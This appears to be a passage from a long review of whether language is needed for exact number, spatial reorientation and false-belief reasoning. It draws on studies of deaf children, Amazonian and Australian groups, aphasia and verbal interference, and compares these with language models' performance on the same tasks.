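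The weakest part of the argument is the suggestion that the results are all noise. Morgan and Kegl selected early learners who had started signing by age ten and used a picture test, so their higher pass rate does not contradict the Australian study. Noise would also not explain why native signers usually do better than late signers, or why Schick and colleagues found the same delay in children who spoke and children who signed.

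The point about everyday life is more convincing, but there is some evidence against it. In *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs*, parents rated deaf children who had received cochlear implants by 20 months of age on practical skills that develop at different ages, from recognising feelings to more advanced reasoning about minds. The deaf children scored lower than hearing children at every level. The ratings did not depend on a laboratory test, but parents may find it harder to judge what a child understands when the child has less language to express it.

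Some researchers reply that everyday interaction needs only an "implicit" understanding of minds, which develops early, and that false-belief tests measure a later, "explicit" kind. Begby objects that psychologists introduced this distinction to explain the difference between toddlers and five-year-olds. Applying it to capable adults is much less plausible, especially if the only evidence that they lack explicit understanding is that they failed the test.

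Deaf children who fail the standard tests may have a real delay in one kind of reasoning and still understand that other people have minds. People can manage most conversations by keeping track of what others can see, want and already know. They less often have to predict what someone will do because of a mistaken belief, and when they get it wrong they can usually watch and correct themselves. Peterson and Wellman found that many deaf children who failed the tests could still explain well why someone had acted on a mistaken belief, so these children apparently understood more about beliefs than their predictions showed.

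### Where deaf infants look

If deaf children fail false-belief tests because they misunderstand the question, they should do better on tests that don't ask one. Researchers can check this by tracking where children look. *False belief understanding in deaf children* describes the use of this method with hearing children as young as six months.

Meristo and others showed a cartoon to ten deaf and ten hearing children, all just under two years old. A cat chases a mouse through a Y-shaped tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box, then moves to the other while the cat is away. When the cat comes back and enters the tunnel, a child who expects it to act on its outdated belief should look towards the exit by the first box.

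All ten hearing children looked first at the exit where the cat would wrongly expect the mouse, and none of the deaf children did. When the cat had seen where the mouse was, eight children in each group looked first at the correct exit, so the deaf children could follow the cartoon and anticipate the cat's movements. These deaf children had hearing parents and had used hearing aids or implants for only about a year on average. In a later study of somewhat older children, nine native signers looked mostly at the correct exit, as hearing children did, while 13 children with implants did not.

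At face value, these results count against the idea that deaf children's only difficulty is misunderstanding the questions. They also suggest that early language affects how children follow other people's beliefs well before they can discuss them. But researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce the original findings with hearing infants, so a difference between deaf and hearing infants is hard to interpret. All the gaze studies with deaf children come from Meristo's research group and have small samples.

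The group found that eight children with implants, aged about six on average, did better than chance when an experimenter asked them where a character would look, but their gaze during the cartoon was no better than chance. This is the opposite of what one would expect if gaze revealed a basic understanding that children have before they can answer questions.

### Executive function and other differences

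Late access may also affect false-belief scores indirectly, through executive function. This is the ability to control attention, hold information in mind and suppress a first response, such as naming where Sally's toy really is. Meristo and Surian cite research in which native signers matched hearing children on several measures of executive function, while other studies found lower scores among deaf children without early sign language. Quam and colleagues mention a similar pattern for nonverbal memory tests, which could help explain the late learners' trouble with Mr Elephant.

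Executive function probably does not explain the whole delay in understanding beliefs. Adult homesigners who failed false-belief tests could still ignore what was in front of them and say what a photograph would show. But a small weakness in memory or self-control could add to other difficulties. Few studies have measured language, executive function and false belief in the same deaf children.

Family circumstances could matter too, because parents with more money or education might both get a child hearing aids sooner and play more counting games. In Quam and colleagues' study, early learners came from families with higher status on average, and so did the children who succeeded with Mr Elephant. Early access still made a difference after Quam and colleagues adjusted for family status. Santos and colleagues did not collect such information in their first study, and nearly half of the parents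 in their second did not report their education.

The cause of deafness may also affect how well deaf children understand other minds. Among blind children, those whose blindness came from damage to the retina or the nerves had trouble understanding other minds, while those with other kinds of eye problems did not. Both groups had missed the same visual experience, so missing experience alone could not explain the difference. Meristo and Surian know of no study that has compared deaf children by the cause of their deafness. Excluding children with known disabilities helps, but a mild effect on the brain could go unnoticed.

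If late access is the cause, children who wait longer should generally do worse. This seems to be true for number, where the deaf children's delay roughly matched the time they had missed. For false belief, the evidence is mixed. Spanish teenagers who received implants at about 17 months did almost as well as hearing teenagers, while those who received them at nearly three years did worse. But in a study of 45 younger children with implants, age at implantation did not predict false-belief scores. All of those children had received their first implant by 27 months, so the differences in delay may have been too small to have a clear effect.

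## Tests on adults who already have a language

Studies of language deprivation cannot show whether people need language to acquire an ability or each time they use it. Three other kinds of study can help, involving people whose language has few number words, people who have to keep talking while they solve a problem, and people who have lost much of their language through brain damage. Most participants are adults, but one important group is Australian children.

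### Speakers of languages with few number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. They speak a full language but do not count, and they trade without money. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon gave seven of them matching tasks. In the simplest, Gordon laid out a row of batteries and the participant had to lay out the same number. Participants were right about 75% of the time, even with the longest rows. On harder tasks, such as matching a row that pointed away from them, their accuracy on the largest sets fell to zero.

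The Pirahã's answers were almost exactly right on average, but they varied more as the sets got larger. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their average, stayed at about 0.15 for sets of more than three. This means a typical error of about 0.6 for a set of four and 1.2 for a set of eight. College students who estimate without counting have about the same coefficient.

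If a person counts instead and has the same small chance of skipping each item, the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*n*. The coefficient therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it is half as large for 16 items as for four. Whether the coefficient stays constant or falls is thus evidence of whether someone is estimating or counting.

Gordon concluded that people who never learn a number system cannot represent even four or five exactly. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, reached a different conclusion after testing 14 Pirahã adults, who matched spools of thread with balloons. When the spools stood in a row in view, the participants were right on 54 of 56 trials. Gordon's batteries may have rolled on an uneven surface, while the spools stood on a flat table. But when the experimenter dropped the spools one at a time into a cup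 they could not see into, the participants were right on only 12 of 36 trials.

The Pirahã apparently understand that two sets can match exactly, but they struggle to remember an exact number once they can't see the objects. Frank and colleagues think of number words as a technology for remembering exact quantities. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, also concludes that language helps people recognise exact quantities above three.

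The language may not even have a word for "one". When the researchers added spools one by one, everyone called a single spool *hói*. When they started with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six. The word probably means something like "few".

The Mundurukú, who also live in Brazil, have words for one to five but use most of them loosely. Their word for five, which means "one hand", can also describe six to nine dots. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 Mundurukú and ten French speakers. The Mundurukú were good at judging which of two sets of 20 to 80 dots was larger. After watching two groups of dots go into a can, they also judged whether the total was more or less than a third group about as accurately as the French speakers did.

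The Mundurukú had more trouble with exact subtraction. Participants saw up to eight dots go into a can and some come out, then chose whether none, one or two were left. The Mundurukú were nearly always right when there were fewer than four dots at the start. With eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected from guessing. The French speakers found even the larger problems easy.

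Subtraction requires more than knowing that two sets are equal, so a later experiment tested equality more directly. In *Exact Equality and Successor Function*, Izard, Pica and colleagues (2008) showed Mundurukú participants an animation in which each red puzzle piece had a black partner. The red pieces went into a can, where one might be added, removed or replaced. Some red pieces then returned to their partners, and the participant had to decide whether any were left in the can.

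The task was hard, but every group did better than chance, including people who spoke only Mundurukú. They did just as well when the answer depended on one piece as when it depended on five, whereas someone who could only estimate should have found a difference of one much harder. In another task, participants had to match a set of dots or seeds with seeds of their own. They often got exactly the right number, apparently by looking at the items one at a time and picking up a seed for each.

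Most Mundurukú can also recite the Portuguese number words, but like many young children, those who spoke no other Portuguese did not know how to use them. When Izard and colleagues asked them which of two Portuguese numbers was larger, they did no better than chance if either number was above five.

### Counting range within one community

The Pirahã and Mundurukú differ from French or American participants in schooling, trade and much else, so number words may not explain their different scores. A study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia largely avoids this problem, because some Tsimane' adults can count much higher than others. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, gave 30 Tsimane' adults a matching task and estimated the set size at which each person switched from exact to approximate answers. People switched within the range of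 numbers they could count.

People who count higher may also have had more schooling or practice with numbers, which would explain why they are better at matching in general, but not why each person's exact answers stop at or before the last number they know. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, Tsimane' participants could nearly always count higher than the largest number of objects they could correctly hand over, as American children can. We would expect this if people learn the list of number words first and their meanings later.

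Outsiders can also underestimate how many number words a language has. Earlier accounts of Awetý, another Amazonian language, reported five or ten number words, but da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, found a shared system of 20.

### The Australian children

Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues (2008), in *Numerical thought with and without words*, tested children who spoke only Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, two languages of northern Australia with few number words in everyday use. The children did as well as English-speaking children on several number tasks, and their scores depended on age, not language. This result seems to contradict the Amazonian studies.

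Butterworth and Reeve, in *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks*, looked at how the children did this. An adult placed two to nine counters on a mat and covered them, and the child tried to put the same number on another mat. The 13 English speakers, aged four and five, got about 6 of 14 trials right on average. Northern children of the same age got about 6.5, and those aged six and seven got about 9.

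The northern children often remembered where the counters had been and copied the whole arrangement, although the adults had shown them that the positions didn't matter. Copying the arrangement produces the right number without counting. Butterworth, Reeve and Reynolds (2011) found that children from the same two language groups were significantly more accurate in an addition task when they used spatial strategies.

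But the English speakers did so badly that the comparison cannot show much about the value of counting. When more than a few counters lay in an irregular arrangement, 10 of the 13 children got only one trial right between them. The experiment also included no English speakers aged six or seven, who would probably have benefited more from counting. The results show that number words give four-year-olds little advantage on these tasks and that children have other ways to reproduce a set, but not that adults would manage equally well without number words.

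### Counting while repeating the news

If people need words each time they count, they should have to estimate when they are using words for something else. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, gave 35 English-speaking adults the same five tasks that the Pirahã had done. During the tasks, the adults repeated radio news aloud as they heard it through headphones.

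| How the experimenter presented the spools | Pirahã, correct | English speakers repeating news, correct |
|---|---|---|
| In an even row facing the participant's row | 96% | 91% |
| In a row with uneven gaps | 89% | 97% |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 43% | 86% |
| In a row, then hidden | 43% | 84% |
| One at a time into a cup | 33% | 54% |

The English speakers and the Pirahã both did well when they could pair the objects directly, and both did worst on the cup task. The English speakers' coefficient of variation also stayed constant on that task, so they were apparently estimating. They did much better than the Pirahã on the third and fourth tasks. Some English speakers said they had divided the row into small groups, lined the objects up in their heads, or sometimes managed to count anyway.

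A second experiment tested when the interference mattered. Fifteen people were right 66% of the time when they repeated the news only while watching the spools go into the cup, 87% when they repeated it only while laying out their balloons, and 53% when they repeated it throughout. So most of the difficulty came from working out the number of spools.

Talking during a task is distracting, and the distraction itself might worsen performance, so a third experiment compared a verbal distraction, remembering a string of consonants, with a spatial one, remembering positions on a grid. For each of 24 students, the researchers adjusted the length of the lists until both distractions interfered equally with an unrelated visual search. The students then watched dots appear one at a time and tried to produce the same number. They were right 72% of the time with the verbal distraction and 86% with the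 spatial one, and the gap was wider for larger numbers. With the spatial distraction, their coefficient of variation fell as the sets grew, which suggests they were still counting.

The researchers had to discard nearly half of the trials because students had forgotten the consonants or positions, but including those trials gave much the same result. This is good evidence that educated English speakers use words to keep track of numbers, though it does not show that everyone has to. Frank and colleagues point out that some people calculate by picturing an abacus, which lets them represent exact numbers without words.

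### Finding a corner or following a belief while talking

Experiments on spatial and false-belief tasks initially gave similar results, but those results have held up less well. In a 1999 experiment by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and colleagues, disoriented adults who had to repeat speech searched mostly by the shape of the room, as young children do. Adults who had to clap along to a rhythm could still use the colour of one wall as well. This seemed to show that adults need language to combine the room's shape with the wall's colour.

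In 2008, however, Ratliff and Newcombe found that adults repeating speech could use the wall if the experimenter had explained the task beforehand, but ignored it otherwise. A spatial distraction also interfered with using the wall at least as much as repeating speech did. So people can combine the two cues while their language is occupied, and the original effect may have had more to do with attention than with language.

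Research on false beliefs followed a similar course. In 2007, Newton and de Villiers found that adults failed a nonverbal false-belief task while repeating speech but passed it while tapping a rhythm. But tapping a rhythm may be less demanding than repeating speech. Frank and colleagues note that a rhythm contains much less information than speech and is especially easy for people with musical training. In 2011, Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus found that adults could follow other people's beliefs while repeating speech. The next year, Dungan and Saxe used verbal and nonverbal distractions that interfered equally with spatial memory, and found that people did equally well on a false-belief task with either.

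The number experiment found an effect of language even with individually matched distractions, but the belief experiment with matched distractions found no such effect. Adults therefore seem to use words much more for counting than for understanding beliefs.

### People who lose language as adults

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. Because it can last for years, people with aphasia have time to find other ways to do a task, whereas verbal interference lasts only a few minutes. They also had a language while growing up, so an ability that survives aphasia may still have needed language to develop.

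In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose grammar was severely impaired after strokes. The men had trouble with sentences in which word order shows who did what to whom, but they could do written arithmetic in which order also matters, such as subtraction and problems with brackets. They had some difficulty with number words, so they were probably not silently translating the problems into English. They still knew written numerals, which they had learned before their strokes.

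Other patients lose both language and number skills. About 30% of stroke survivors have some difficulty with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that the worst problems are consistently found in people with global aphasia, who have severe trouble both speaking and understanding. But a large stroke can damage several neighbouring parts of the brain, so two abilities can disappear together even if neither depends on the other. Patients who keep one ability after losing the other therefore provide better evidence than patients who lose both. Varley's patients show that some people can calculate with very little grammar, but not how common this is.

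People with aphasia can also understand false beliefs. In 2000, Varley and Siegal reported that a man with severe aphasia passed false-belief tests, although he could barely use or understand sentences. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) accept that people with aphasia generally have no pronounced difficulty understanding other minds. They suggest that language may instead help people develop this understanding, since people mostly learn what others think by being told.

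Aphasia does seem to affect some other kinds of reasoning. According to Lupyan and colleagues, Baldo and colleagues found in 2015 that people with aphasia did worse on reasoning tests that are supposed to be nonverbal. Another study found that they had trouble focusing on one feature of an object, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Healthy adults also find this harder during verbal interference, so damage outside the language areas is less likely to explain the whole problem.

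Baldo's team also tested Chelsea, the woman who first heard speech clearly at 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tests but poorly on tests of reasoning. This is one of the few cases where people who lost language and someone who learned it very late have shown the same kind of difficulty. Solving unfamiliar visual puzzles may depend on language to a different degree than doing familiar arithmetic, so this finding does not contradict Varley's results.

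### What brain imaging adds

Brain scans can show whether healthy people use the same parts of the brain for language and for other kinds of thinking. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have identified a language network, mostly on the left side of the brain, that becomes active when people listen to or read sentences. It does not when they work with numbers, interpret actions or think about other people's minds without using words. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought does not depend on it. Some researchers apply this distinction between language and thought to language models.

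This fits well with the aphasia cases, because arithmetic and understanding beliefs can survive damage to the language network if they rely on other parts of the brain. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that people stop counting when they have to remember consonants. This may be because counting relies more on silently repeating words than on the parts of the brain that put sentences together. Someone can say "six, seven, eight" in their head without having to understand a sentence.

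Lupyan and colleagues argue that separate brain areas do not show that language is unimportant for other kinds of thinking. As people become skilled at language, the areas that process sounds and grammar may become specialised and distinct from the rest, but those other areas may still work as they do because of what the person learned through language. They give the example of vision, a separate system that language can still affect, since hearing a word can help someone see an object they would otherwise miss.

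Scans of adults are a poor basis for conclusions about childhood. A child may need conversation to learn to understand beliefs, but later think about them as an adult without using the language network. This is only a possibility, and the evidence that language matters during development has to come from elsewhere, mainly from people who went without it.

### Where the results clash with language deprivation

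The most surprising difference in the number tests is between the Pirahã and the Nicaraguan homesigners. When the experimenter's objects stayed in view, the Pirahã matched their number almost perfectly if the two sets were in facing rows. The homesigners got only 61% of the larger sets right. Neither group had words for large exact numbers, so the lack of such words can't explain the difference.

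The experimenters had first shown the Pirahã what to do with two or three objects, placing each balloon directly in front of a spool. This may have given them the idea of pairing. The homesigners used their fingers to represent the objects instead, which may have distracted them from an easier method. Growing up with a full language may also have helped the Pirahã in some way unrelated to number words, but these studies cannot test that.

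Keeping track of large exact numbers does seem to require symbols, both to learn the skill and to use it each time. The symbols do not have to be spoken words, as the men who calculated with written numerals show. IC had learned his symbols with little other language.

The Nicaraguan retest left open whether new mental-state signs helped people learn how beliefs work or only helped them talk themselves through the false-belief stories. The first explanation is more likely, because people with aphasia can pass false-belief tests, and so can healthy adults while another task occupies their language. This explanation also reconciles the homesigners' failures with the aphasia results, since the people with aphasia had decades of conversation before they lost their language.

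The corner-finding results are harder to reconcile. Ratliff and Newcombe's adults could use the coloured wall while talking if they knew what the task was, much as a hint helped Shusterman and colleagues' four-year-olds. But inattention does not explain the mistakes of the first-cohort signers in Nicaragua well, because they were clearly trying to work out the answer. Years of describing where things are may help people develop this skill even if they don't need the words later.

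## Language models given the same psychological tasks

Language models are trained on more descriptions of rooms, beliefs and quantities than anyone could read in a lifetime. Text-only models learn about these things solely from text, not from experiences such as searching for a toy or watching someone make a mistake. Researchers have given models written versions of many psychological tests used with people, most often the false-belief task.

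### What text alone teaches about false beliefs

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models from five families, all with publicly available weights. Twenty were trained only to predict text, and the other 21 were also trained to follow instructions. The passages and human answers came from a 2023 study led by Trott, which had tested a single model, a version of GPT-3.

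In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, for 192 passages in all. The versions varied whether the first character saw the move, and whether the last sentence was about what that character "thinks" or where they "look". They also varied which place the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last, so a model could not do well just by repeating the last place mentioned.

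Suppose John puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a basket while he is away. The passage ends with "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers look up the probability the model gives to each possible next word. If "box" gets 0.06 and "basket" gets 0.03, the log odds are

ln(0.06 / 0.03) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Positive log odds mean the model favours the box, which is correct here. The other 0.91 of the probability goes to words that don't matter for the test. If John had watched the move, the right answer would be the basket, and the log odds should be negative. A model whose log odds fell only to 0.2 would be sensitive to what John saw but would still wrongly favour the box.

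Fourteen of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to what the character knew, all in the right direction. On average across all the models, the odds of the original place over the new one were about four and a half times lower when the character had seen the move (a drop of 1.5 in log odds). But average accuracy was only 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. The best models got 74.5% right, and the 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, got 82.7%. The top scores came from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), including the one without instruction training, so instruction training does not explain those scores.

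Trott and colleagues tested whether the statistics of language could explain people's answers by predicting those answers from each model's log odds. If the statistics were enough, knowing whether John saw the move would not improve the prediction. It improved the prediction for every model, so people were evidently using something about John's knowledge that these models had not picked up from text.

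Text might still be able to teach it. Among these models, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The researchers also tested seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters. The best reached only 73.4%, although the trend suggested that a somewhat larger model would match people. All of these models were trained on far more language than a person ever encounters, so people must learn more from each sentence or learn from something besides sentences.

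After allowing for what John had seen, both people and models were more likely to choose the original, outdated place when the last sentence read "John thinks the book is in the" than when it read "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" implies a mistake, since speakers tend to use it when they doubt what follows. The human effect fell in the middle of the models' range, so language statistics are enough to account for it. But what John had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

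This bears on the theory that children come to understand false beliefs through sentences with verbs like "think". A model can learn from text that what follows "think" is often untrue. But even with that knowledge, these models were worse than people at working out who believes what.

### From GPT-3 to the leading models of 2026

The debate over whether models understand beliefs began with earlier, better-known systems. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 false-belief tasks that a research assistant had written for the purpose, and it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2024 Strachan and others gave models a wider range of tests, and GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony.

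Ullman had already shown in 2023 that such success could be fragile. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3 still answered as if they could not. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found that models did much better on such stories when the text spelled out inferences that people normally make for themselves. For the transparent bag, that could mean adding that the person can see what is inside. Some of these failures may therefore have come from not inferring that the person could see the contents, rather than from an inability to reason about beliefs.

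By 2026 the ordinary versions of these tasks were so easy that they could not distinguish good models from each other. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 Mini, which can all write out their reasoning before they answer. They all got the Sally and Anne questions right, and only Grok 3 Mini made a mistake when asked what one character thinks another believes.

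The researchers also wrote 14 new questions in the style of Ullman's, because newer models might have been trained on the originals. The models did well on ten. On the other four, every model scored zero, except GPT-5, which got half marks on two. In one of these four stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look for it on the chest, and described the story as a classic false-belief task. This answer seems to be wrong because a flower lying on top of a suitcase is in plain view, so Adu would see it straight away.

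De Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-5 and Claude have also learned from images. A simpler explanation is that the story looks so much like the standard one that the models give the standard answer. Reasoning seems to help them avoid this mistake in easier cases. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that a man who had himself filled a shoe box with toys and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe it contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer.

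Newer models have trouble with questions about beliefs about beliefs when the story has many events. An example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This question is easy if all four watched the cake's last move together, because the answer is just where it went. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that only three of the 120 questions with four layers of belief in an older benchmark required a separate event for each layer. They then wrote 1,000 questions that do require this and had four leading models answer them without reasoning first.

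| Model | One layer | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |

In a small trial, people correctly answered about 9% of the questions with four or five layers, although they could not reread the story and the models could. With reasoning switched on, the models averaged about 60% on four-layer questions in the written narratives. The scores in the first column are the most surprising because those questions ask only what one character believes. A model that answers every Sally and Anne question correctly can still make mistakes when a story has more people coming and going.

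Two smaller models, whose internal workings You and colleagues could examine, often answered a simpler question than the one they had been asked. For example, they might give what Amy thinks Ben thinks and leave out Carol and Dan. On questions with four layers of belief, such answers made up 75% of one model's errors and 50% of the other's.

Games test whether a model can act on its guesses about someone else's mind. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when it was prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.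 In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to more and less sophisticated opponents and did better than people. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 also outperformed people at planning actions that would lead others to hold particular beliefs, true or false.

The leading models can therefore do much of what false-belief tests require, and some of it better than people, but they did not learn this from text alone. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues noted in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) that developers were already supplementing text prediction with other methods, because more text improved models' grammar more reliably than their reasoning or social understanding.

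The additions might matter less than they seem. De Haan and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach some of the time. If this holds for reasoning about beliefs, the ability came from earlier training and reinforcement learning made it reliable. Checking this would require testing a leading model before and after each stage of its training, which outsiders usually can't do.

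### Counting, magnitude and addition

People who cannot count have to estimate, and their errors grow gradually with the size of the set, but language models fail differently. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many items there were. They estimated the length up to which each model usually gave the exact answer. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627.

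A model almost always counts exactly right up to its limit. Beyond that, accuracy typically drops from above 80% to below 20% within a tenth of the limit, or about five items for a model that can count to 50. The Pirahã's estimates were typically off by 15% of the number, which would be seven or eight items for a set of 50. Someone estimating this way would rarely get 45 or 55 exactly right, but would seldom be far off.

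Some of the wrong answers were round numbers, much as the Nicaraguan homesigners rounded to whole hands when they saw cards too briefly to count. Others were off by exactly 100. One Gemini model made this mistake in 32 of its 47 errors past its limit, and the last digit of its answers was always correct. People estimating a quantity by eye don't make that kind of mistake. It looks more like losing a digit partway through a written sum, although Dai and Fan found that the model made the same error when it had to write the number in words.

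The models do not seem to count the way a child does after grasping the cardinal principle, either. A child who can count seven toys can also count seven knocks. One leading model could count "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Letting models reason did not change the median limit, although it used over 200 times as much text. Dai and Fan think this is because the items are identical, so a model can't record in its notes which ones it has already counted. A person can cross items off with a pencil. The models had no tools in this test, and a model that could run a short program would have no trouble.

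A model may contain more information about a number than its answer shows. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes a method that recovers the correct count almost perfectly from a model's middle layers, even when the model outputs the wrong digit. The paper concludes that the model encodes the count but can't output it. If so, its difficulty is nearly the reverse of that of the homesigners, who had no stable symbol for eight or nine. The model has the number words but doesn't reliably connect its internal count to the right one.

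But a model may not use the information that researchers can extract from it, so Dai and Fan altered the internal signal from which they had read the count in six models. Altering it at the end of the prompt left the answer unchanged, but altering it at every item, partway through the network, changed the answer in three of the six. So at least some models build up a running count as they process the items. Beyond a model's limit, the early layers of most models still carried a weak signal that rose with the true number. This is the closest these results come to approximate number, but the last layers did not pass the signal on.

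Researchers disagree about how language models represent numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compare these representations with human number sense, in which numbers seem closer together as they get larger. Other papers report that models space numbers evenly, or store them digit by digit in base ten.

Some models add using repeating codes for numbers, like positions on a clock face, which have no obvious human counterpart. Dai and Fan cite several studies that found such codes, including one by Kantamneni and Tegmark. On a clock with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180. The position at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15. 107 and 108 are as far apart on the clock as 7 and 8, so they are as easy to distinguish,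 which is not true of approximate number. But 7 and 107 share a position, so a model also needs clocks with more positions or some representation of overall size.

AI systems proved major open theorems in mathematics in 2026, which shows that neural networks can learn to reason exactly about problems far harder than a row of letters. But those systems relied on much more than text prediction, including reinforcement learning and programs that check proofs, so their success doesn't show that text alone is enough to teach exact reasoning.

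The models are also less exact with pictures than with text. Claude Fable 5 could count 317 letters in Dai and Fan's test, but in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) it solved 3.5% of a set of visual puzzles, several of which involved counting faces, shapes or regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

### Rotations, maps and other points of view

The reorientation task is hard to turn into text without giving away the answer. To describe the room, an experimenter would have to write something like "the toy is in the corner to the left of the red wall". On Spelke's theory, people use language to combine the direction with the wall's color, and the description would already combine them. Written tests of spatial ability therefore mostly cover other things, such as rotation and point of view.

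*SpatialText* (2026) tested models with between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters on written descriptions of real and computer-generated scenes, and found that they struggled most with taking another perspective. They could describe a scene fluently and still get its geometry wrong, though the larger models were more consistent. Models that have little but language find such problems hard, even though the Nicaraguan homesigners could work out another person's view of a toy truck without a shared language.

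Some models that accept images seem to work out another person's viewpoint by simply swapping "left" and "right". *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models did fairly well when the other viewpoint was directly opposite, but worse at intermediate angles. If someone is facing you, their left is your right, so swapping the two words gives the correct answer. The swap doesn't work for someone standing at an angle of 60 degrees, because the model would have to work out how the scene looks from there.

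Results on mental imagery are mixed. In one classic puzzle, people imagine a capital D turned onto its flat side with a J underneath, which makes an umbrella. Psychologists used to think that people needed a mental picture to solve problems like this. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 could solve them from written instructions, including new problems that could not have been in their training data. The paper attributes this to reasoning with propositions, which are statements about shapes, rather than with anything like a picture.

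Paper folding was much harder. In *MentalBlackboard*, Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict where the holes would be after someone folds a sheet, punches it and unfolds it. On the text version, o3 got 25% right. The geometry of each step is simple. If the fold runs along the line *x* = 0, a hole at (*x*, *y*) produces a second one at (−*x*, *y*). But each fold can double the number of holes, so three folds can turn one punch into eight, and one wrong reflection makes the whole answer wrong. The models often unfolded the sheet in the right order but reflected the holes incorrectly. A rough description of each shape may be enough for the letter puzzles, but folding requires exact positions at every step.

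A network trained only to predict sequences can form something like a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on routes through small grids. A model that learned to predict random routes developed an internal layout of the grid and used it once it had seen enough of the route. Models trained to produce shortest paths relied on the explicit directions instead. The routes were written as strings of steps, which contain far more information about where things are than ordinary prose does, so the experiment shows what prediction can achieve with very informative data.

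*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested whether training on images helps models solve spatial problems in text. It compared text-only models with versions of the same models that had also learned to answer questions about pictures. The models had to count the rectangles and trapeziums formed by a list of line coordinates. This was much easier when they could see the drawing, but with only the coordinates, the models with image training did no better than those without it. Pictures could still help, because only two model families were suitable for the comparison and an additional kind of training did improve results. But a text-only model's failure on a spatial problem is weak evidence that it failed for lack of pictures.

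### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

Psychologists designed the false-belief task to rule out the ways a child might answer correctly without understanding beliefs. A language model has other ways to do so, most obviously by having seen the test in its training data. The Sally and Anne story appears in many articles and textbooks, usually with the answer. Writing new stories prevents a model from reciting a remembered answer, but the familiar plot still suggests the usual one, which is the object's original location.

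The best protection against a memorized answer is a second version of the story in which that answer is wrong. In half of the passages Trott and colleagues used, for example, the character watched the object being moved. The transparent bag works the same way, because the character can see what is inside. Using models whose training text is public also helps, since researchers can search it for the test. This is a good reason to take the open models' modest scores seriously, even though the leading models do better.

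A stricter test is whether a model makes the same prediction when a problem looks different but has the same structure. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of stories. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box and a basket about 50 steps away, and has beliefs about which fruit is in each. In the other, the character chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about what kind of film each is. Every combination of beliefs and preferences in one set has a counterpart in the other.

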